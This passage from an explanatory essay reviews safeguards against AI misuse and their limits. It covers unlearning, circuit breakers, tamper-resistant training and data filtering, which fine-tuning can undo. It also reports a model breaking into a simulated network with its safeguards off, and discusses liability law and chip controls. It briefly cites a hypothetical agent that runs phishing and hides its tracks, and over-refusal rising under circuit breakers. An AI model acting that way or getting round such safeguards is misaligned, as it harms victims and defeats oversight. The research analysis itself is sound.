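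RMU's main drawback, shown in the bottom two rows of the table, is that it removes too much knowledge. Zephyr fell to chance on MMLU's virology questions, even though they are introductory. The overall average barely moved because the large losses were in only two of 57 subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a retain set of harmless biology and computing texts could make RMU more precise. They had collected such texts, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia, because training on texts too similar to the forget set restored some of the removed knowledge.

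Giving vetted users access to the full model would spare professional virologists this loss. It would help a nursing student or a small company's only IT worker less, because they need the harmless knowledge but are unlikely to go through vetting to get it.

### Is the knowledge gone?

A model's activations can contain an answer that the model doesn't give. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. The team also ran an automated search for jailbreaks against Yi-34B. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. The jailbreak result is weak evidence, since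 it covers one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

Neither check rules out that the weights still contain the knowledge in some form. Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. When they trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, its score recovered, and they concede that RMU does not stop relearning in open-weight models. Other researchers later found that much of the lost score can be restored. Li and colleagues replied that their paper was mainly about customers who fine-tune a model through an API, where the provider can repeat the unlearning.

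The reply is fair for closed models, where it makes little difference whether knowledge is absent or just inaccessible, but those models already have other safeguards. On an open-weight model, RMU would probably stop casual users but fail against anyone who knows how to fine-tune. Most of the later work tries to make unlearning withstand fine-tuning.

### Safeguards that are harder to undo

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-authored, extended RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. A circuit breaker acts on the activations that accompany a harmful answer, so it can interrupt the model partway through the answer, whatever prompt led to it.

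Zou and colleagues dropped the random target, which needed a lot of tuning. On harmful text, their method penalizes similarity between the new and old activations, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. If the old activation was (1, 0) and the new one is (0, 1), they are at right angles, so the cosine and the penalty are both zero.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on two small open-weight models against a range of attacks it hadn't seen in training. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss in general ability. The method also cut LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B's compliance by 84% when the attack was hidden in an image. However, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should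 never produce. Much of virology doesn't fit that description, because an answer that could help an attacker can also help a vaccine researcher.

Circuit breakers are a good defence against jailbreaks, but they don't solve the problem of open weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers quickly lost their effect after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, which many honest users do.

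Hendrycks's group addressed fine-tuning directly in a second paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024), with Hendrycks and Mazeika as senior authors. The paper proposed a method called TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover the hazardous knowledge, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. As in RMU, a second term in the loss protects the model's general ability.

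The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on WMDP biology. After the attacks, a version protected by RMU averaged 64.9%, so it had regained nearly all the removed knowledge, while the TAR version averaged 35.2%. However, TAR also lowered the biology version's score on the rest of MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss that a developer who wants people to use its model is unlikely to accept.

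Later tests of TAR were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that found it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien's group left TAR out of its own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. TAR's designers showed that a model can resist the tampering attacks they tried, which is weaker than showing that it can resist an attacker who chooses a new one.

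Unlearning research has continued outside Hendrycks's group. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to fix the gibberish that methods like RMU produce. They calculate a quantity called energy from the scores a model gives to possible next words. Energy is low when the model has a confident answer and high when it would choose words almost at random. They train the model to have high energy on unwanted topics, and the system gives a normal refusal when it detects high energy. They report gains over earlier methods of about 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models, averaged across three benchmarks, of which only WMDP concerns weapons.

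Unlearning is also hard to set up in practice. In *UnlearningSoup* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues found that small changes in a method's settings caused large swings in performance. Finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and moving to a new model or dataset took about six more. They reduce this work by averaging the weights of several unlearned models. Their WMDP experiments still use Zephyr-7B, one of the three models in the 2024 paper. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how unlearning would perform on the systems that most worry biosecurity experts.

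### Leaving the knowledge out of training

The Overview also suggested removing biological data before training. In 2024 Li and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because attackers could put the information back by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested that objection and found the approach stronger than expected.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In one version, all the flagged documents were discarded, about 8% of the total. In another, for the last phase of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the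 team found no loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. This makes sense if fine-tuning mostly uncovers knowledge that a model already has, since a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from scratch.

The attack still took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used text amounting to less than 0.1% of the models' training data. A well-funded group could go much further. The models were also weak, since the team trained the unfiltered one only until it got half of the WMDP biology questions right. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

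O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding documents with false information about biological threats. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary from the documents to guess better.

By 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data but, according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far companies have followed the 2023 suggestion.

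### Is dangerous ability a matter of stored knowledge?

Better filters can't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker could also fine-tune the model.

This weakness can be useful for a closed model. A provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for vetted users, instead of training a separate unfiltered model for them.

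Novices studied by Zhang and colleagues did far better with a language model than with the internet alone, so explaining and applying information is a large part of what models contribute. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the model may add little, but this is too optimistic for beginners. WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge, and removing facts doesn't necessarily remove the troubleshooting skill that the Virology Capabilities Test measures.

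Cybersecurity is an even harder case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders reviewed its security design and planted no way in, so a model had to find one itself. Both of the OpenAI models in the title succeeded, and the institute reported that they did original security research in the process. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

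The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. But these advantages don't account for the models' original research. A model that can find a new weakness by studying a system doesn't need to have memorized it, so a developer couldn't have prevented the discovery by filtering out documents.

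Unlearning might still have slowed the models down, since they presumably relied on a lot of ordinary security knowledge, but the institute didn't test that. A developer would have to make the model worse at reading and reasoning about code to remove the ability itself, and those skills are much of what customers pay for. Li and colleagues had already warned that unlearning cyber knowledge could harm defenders as much as attackers.

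Removal suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model can't easily deduce how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory. Somebody has to do the experiment, and a developer can try to keep the results out of the model. In cybersecurity a model can run its own experiments on a computer within seconds, so protection depends more on restricting access to the strongest models and fixing weaknesses before attackers find them. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

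## Legal liability for developers and coordination between states

Vetting customers, filtering training data and testing safeguards cost money, and a developer that skips them may never have to pay for the resulting harm. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want companies to be legally liable for what their AI systems do.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers are often better placed than customers to make a general-purpose model safe, because they have more control over it. Customers can still prompt or fine-tune the model for many tasks, some of them harmful. The price of a subscription covers chips and salaries, but not the harm the service may do to outsiders, such as people killed in an attack that a chatbot made easier. If developers had to compensate victims, they would have a reason to reduce the risk and insure against the rest, and their prices would rise to reflect the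 danger.

In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks writes that a developer might be held liable if it leaks a dangerous AI or if its model gives a user step-by-step instructions for building illegal weapons. He adds that lawsuits can hold companies accountable even where regulators are underfunded or too close to the industry.

### Negligence and strict liability

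Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, whereas under the ordinary rule of negligence the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. The law makes such people pay for injuries whatever precautions they took, because the activity is unusual and dangerous even when done carefully.

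*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) explains that courts usually ask narrow questions about negligence. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask only whether AI companies followed established safety practices. A company could then build a model that no known safeguard makes safe, apply the usual safeguards and owe nothing for the harm it causes. Strict liability would make the company weigh whether to build the model at all.

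Negligence is also hard to prove when the developer holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses this argument to support its model bill, which would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer strict liability only as one example of a liability regime. They write that any regime should at least cover harm that companies could have prevented through more careful development, testing or standards. That minimum is close to a negligence standard, so the proposal is less radical than the example suggests.

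### Harm too large to pay for

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attack using a company's model will do $1 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The safeguard would reduce expected damages by 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million a year, so a company that would have to pay for all the damage would buy it. But a start-up worth $100 million can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. The safeguard would save it only 0.005 × $100 million = $500,000 a year, so the start-up wouldn't buy it. The safeguard pays for itself only if a company has at least $400 million to lose.

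No company could pay for the damage caused by the worst attacks. The textbook gives the example of a pandemic that kills one person in 100, which could easily cause tens of trillions of dollars in damages. A catastrophe of that size might also disrupt the courts.

Compulsory insurance, which most countries already require of drivers, would help with the middle range. If the start-up had to carry $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so buying the safeguard would save it $3 million overall. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the safeguard works, and it has no long record of AI-assisted attacks to learn from. Insurance also depends on legal liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, because a company that owes victims nothing has little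 to insure.

Weil proposes punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which also describes his plan for insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes the punitive damages idea as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Since courts can't collect damages after the worst has happened, they would award extra damages for a smaller disaster that could have been far worse. This works better for accidents than for terrorism. A faulty system may cause several small disasters before a large one, but a competent terrorist group may give no warning, and a plot that the police stop may leave no injured person to sue.

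In the textbook, Hendrycks also argues that liability does little to deter developers who don't expect their systems to cause great harm. Weil, by contrast, sees liability as useful when people disagree deeply about risk, because a court can assign blame after the harm even if nobody agreed on the danger beforehand. Victims can collect damages regardless of what the developer believed, but an overconfident developer will still take too few precautions unless its premium is set by an insurer that rates the risk higher.

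### When a criminal does the harm

When someone uses an AI model to commit a crime, the developer may not be liable for the victim's injury, because courts often do not hold a defendant responsible for another person's deliberate crime unless the defendant should have foreseen it. Companies that test whether their models can help people make biological weapons can hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. A negligence rule could therefore punish them for testing, whereas strict liability would give them no reason to avoid learning about the risks.

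Some proposals don't cover deliberate misuse. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make a developer liable for harm done by its AI if a human who did the same thing would be liable, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal identities through phishing emails and hides its tracks. If a terrorist used the AI, the developer would not be liable under this rule, because the terrorist intended the harm.

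In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making developers "presumptively partially responsible" when someone uses their systems to cause significant harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer would be held partly responsible unless it could show that it should not be. Hendrycks and his coauthors prefer this to licensing because the best safeguards can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

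If each party pays only its share of the damages, victims may recover little from an attacker who is dead or penniless. The Institute for Law & AI recommends joint and several liability, under which victims can generally collect the full amount from any responsible party. That would help victims, but a developer that played a small part in a crime could have to pay nearly all of the damages.

The premise that developers control their models is weaker for open-weight releases, though the developer did choose to publish the weights. Under a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), the developer remains the legal manufacturer unless a third party alters the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. Fine-tuning to remove refusals is well known in the field, so a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. The rule would make large companies more cautious about release,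 but a foreign developer or a small laboratory with few assets might ignore it.

Critics worry that liability would hold back useful technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work?* (2025) lists technologies that flourished with limited exposure to lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, companies will build it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. This argument is more convincing for profitable chatbots than for a free vaccine-design tool, whose benefits go mostly to people who never pay for it.

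The legal scholars Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung accept liability but see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disputes this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Their case is stronger than Weil's for mass-casualty attacks, because compensation comes too late and no company could pay it. The textbook also combines liability with regulation and defences.

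### What became law

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. The reasonable-care standard was much closer to negligence than to strict liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

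A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives victims of an attack no new right to compensation.

The European Commission also dropped its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive in February 2025, according to AI Standard of Care. The directive was meant to help victims obtain evidence and prove that an AI system caused their injury. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so some open-weight models may not be covered.

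Developer liability has gained unexpected support in Washington. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is enough. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts alone, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should be held responsible. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

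Congress has several bills that would change this:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced one that would make operators and developers liable, criminally as well as civilly, for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. As Hawley described it, developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.
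- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would cover defective design and failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Trahan's draft comes closest to the strict liability proposed in the Overview. At a hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), although he thought state tort law could already support some claims. The previous day at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

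Other drafts could take powers away from the states. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan bills on independent testing and liability after they take over in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Congress has yet to choose between negligence and strict liability, a question the Overview also left open.

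### Terrorists and rival states

American courts can do little about a model that a foreign developer publishes, so national liability leaves a gap that only other governments can close. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes different approaches to rival states and terrorists. Rival states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would limit their capabilities by controlling chips, securing model weights and putting safeguards on publicly available models.

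Rival states may cooperate to prevent the malicious use of AI because none of them gains from arming terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear and chemical materials under the Nunn–Lugar programme, out of self-preservation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that China will likewise safeguard its AI chips if the United States does so first.

The textbook describes several ways for states to coordinate. For civilian AI, an international body could set standards and certify that each country enforces them, as happens in aviation. The United States can close its airspace to countries that break international aviation standards, and states could similarly deny markets or chips to AI companies from countries with weak rules. For military AI, Hendrycks considers three approaches. Nonproliferation treaties limit who has a weapon, but countries that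 already have advanced AI would still have reason to race each other. Verification lets rivals check each other's restraint, as inspectors do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but might require access to any site in a country. A monopoly over the largest computing projects would end the race, provided its owners had the right mission.

Hendrycks has become more sceptical of monopoly. The 2024 textbook calls a well-run monopoly a much easier route to safe AI than verification or treaties, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against an American attempt at monopoly on the grounds that China would sabotage it before it succeeded. A monopoly would also create a risk of misuse by whoever controlled it. Civilian standards seem the most useful of these tools against terrorists, who are more likely to misuse a company's model than to obtain an army's.

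### Controlling chips

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because nobody can download them and officials can count them. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the vast majority of advanced AI chips, and it depended on chipmaking machines from an industry led by the Dutch company ASML.

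Under the proposed licensing system, sellers would tell the government who is buying each high-end chip and report later transfers. Inspectors would check that the chips were in their recorded locations, with help from tamper-evident cameras in data centres. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

Firmware, the code closest to a chip's hardware, could add a second check. A chip can estimate its position by exchanging signals with known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond shows that the chip is at most 150 km away. The firmware could shut down a chip that is in the wrong country. It could also require regular permission from the chip's maker for the chip to keep working, or block connections to chips outside an approved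 list.

Hendrycks and his colleagues say that these features would reduce smuggling but not give perfect security. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, objected to mandatory shutdown features in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against a chip that only reports roughly where it is.

A more basic problem is that the same licences are meant to keep chips from both terrorists and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates smuggling with a company in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. China has an interest in keeping chips from terrorists, but its officials have little reason to help run a system that also keeps them from China.

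### Falling training costs

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores. This supports the claim that groups with few chips will lag behind the leaders, but not that they will stay below a fixed level of danger, because the computing power needed to reach a given level keeps falling.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will need 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. Chips also improve, and by the textbook's figure the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.7-fold in two. If the first model cost $100 million to train, an equivalent one would cost about $1.6 million two years later.

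The textbook acknowledges that efficiency gains could undermine compute controls, but cites projections that it will be decades before anyone can train a system like GPT-4 on a basic graphics chip. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly 8,000 in five years, so those projections look much too slow. However, that rate may not hold, and small groups may not learn the leading companies' methods. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states protect research ideas as well as model weights, which could help keep those methods from spreading.

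Regulators could lower their compute threshold sixfold every year, but they would soon be supervising universities and ordinary businesses. Some dangerous systems are already below any practical threshold. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, researchers altered a drug-discovery model in 2022 to favour toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical agents. A terrorist who can download a capable model also doesn't need to train one, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Compute controls are therefore more useful against a hostile state or a large organization than against a small cell, and they mainly delay both.

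### Securing the weights

Thieves could bypass chip controls by stealing a trained model. The textbook describes methods such as phishing, bribery and attacks on a developer's suppliers, and notes that researchers have recovered parts of some OpenAI models through ordinary API access. Basic defences include multifactor authentication and giving as few people as possible access to the weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose programmes to catch disloyal insiders, compulsory penetration testing by outsiders, and warnings from intelligence agencies about hackers' methods.

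Hendrycks and his colleagues aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees from stealing AI models, but not a superpower. They argue that stopping a superpower could take years and force out many of the Chinese researchers American companies depend on. This compromise is sensible if a state that steals a model keeps it secret. It is riskier if that state has weak security itself or passes the model to an armed group it supports. Their proposal to loosen legal limits on background checks also has a drawback, because those limits exist to prevent discrimination.

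### Agreements and export controls in practice

The proposed ban on releasing expert-level virology AIs is modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after joining it. A ban on publishing weights would be easier to monitor, because publication is public. Enforcement would be harder, because terrorists anywhere could use weights released in a single country that refused to join.

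Existing agreements fall well short of such a ban. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized that AI could cause catastrophic harm in biotechnology and cybersecurity, but they accepted no binding limits. The Council of Europe's binding AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national security. Neither agreement forbids publishing a model's weights.

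The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending the license requirement to much of the world. The rule would have come close to the record-keeping that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

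Opponents of controls see this as the right direction. They argue that restrictions concentrate power, slow American companies and help China win, and that AI favours defenders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call that position neither credible nor coherent, and theirs is the stronger argument in biology, where attackers have the advantage. But selling chips to vetted Chinese companies differs from selling them to terrorists. A government could loosen controls on a rival and still track every chip, which is the part of the proposal that matters most for preventing malicious use.
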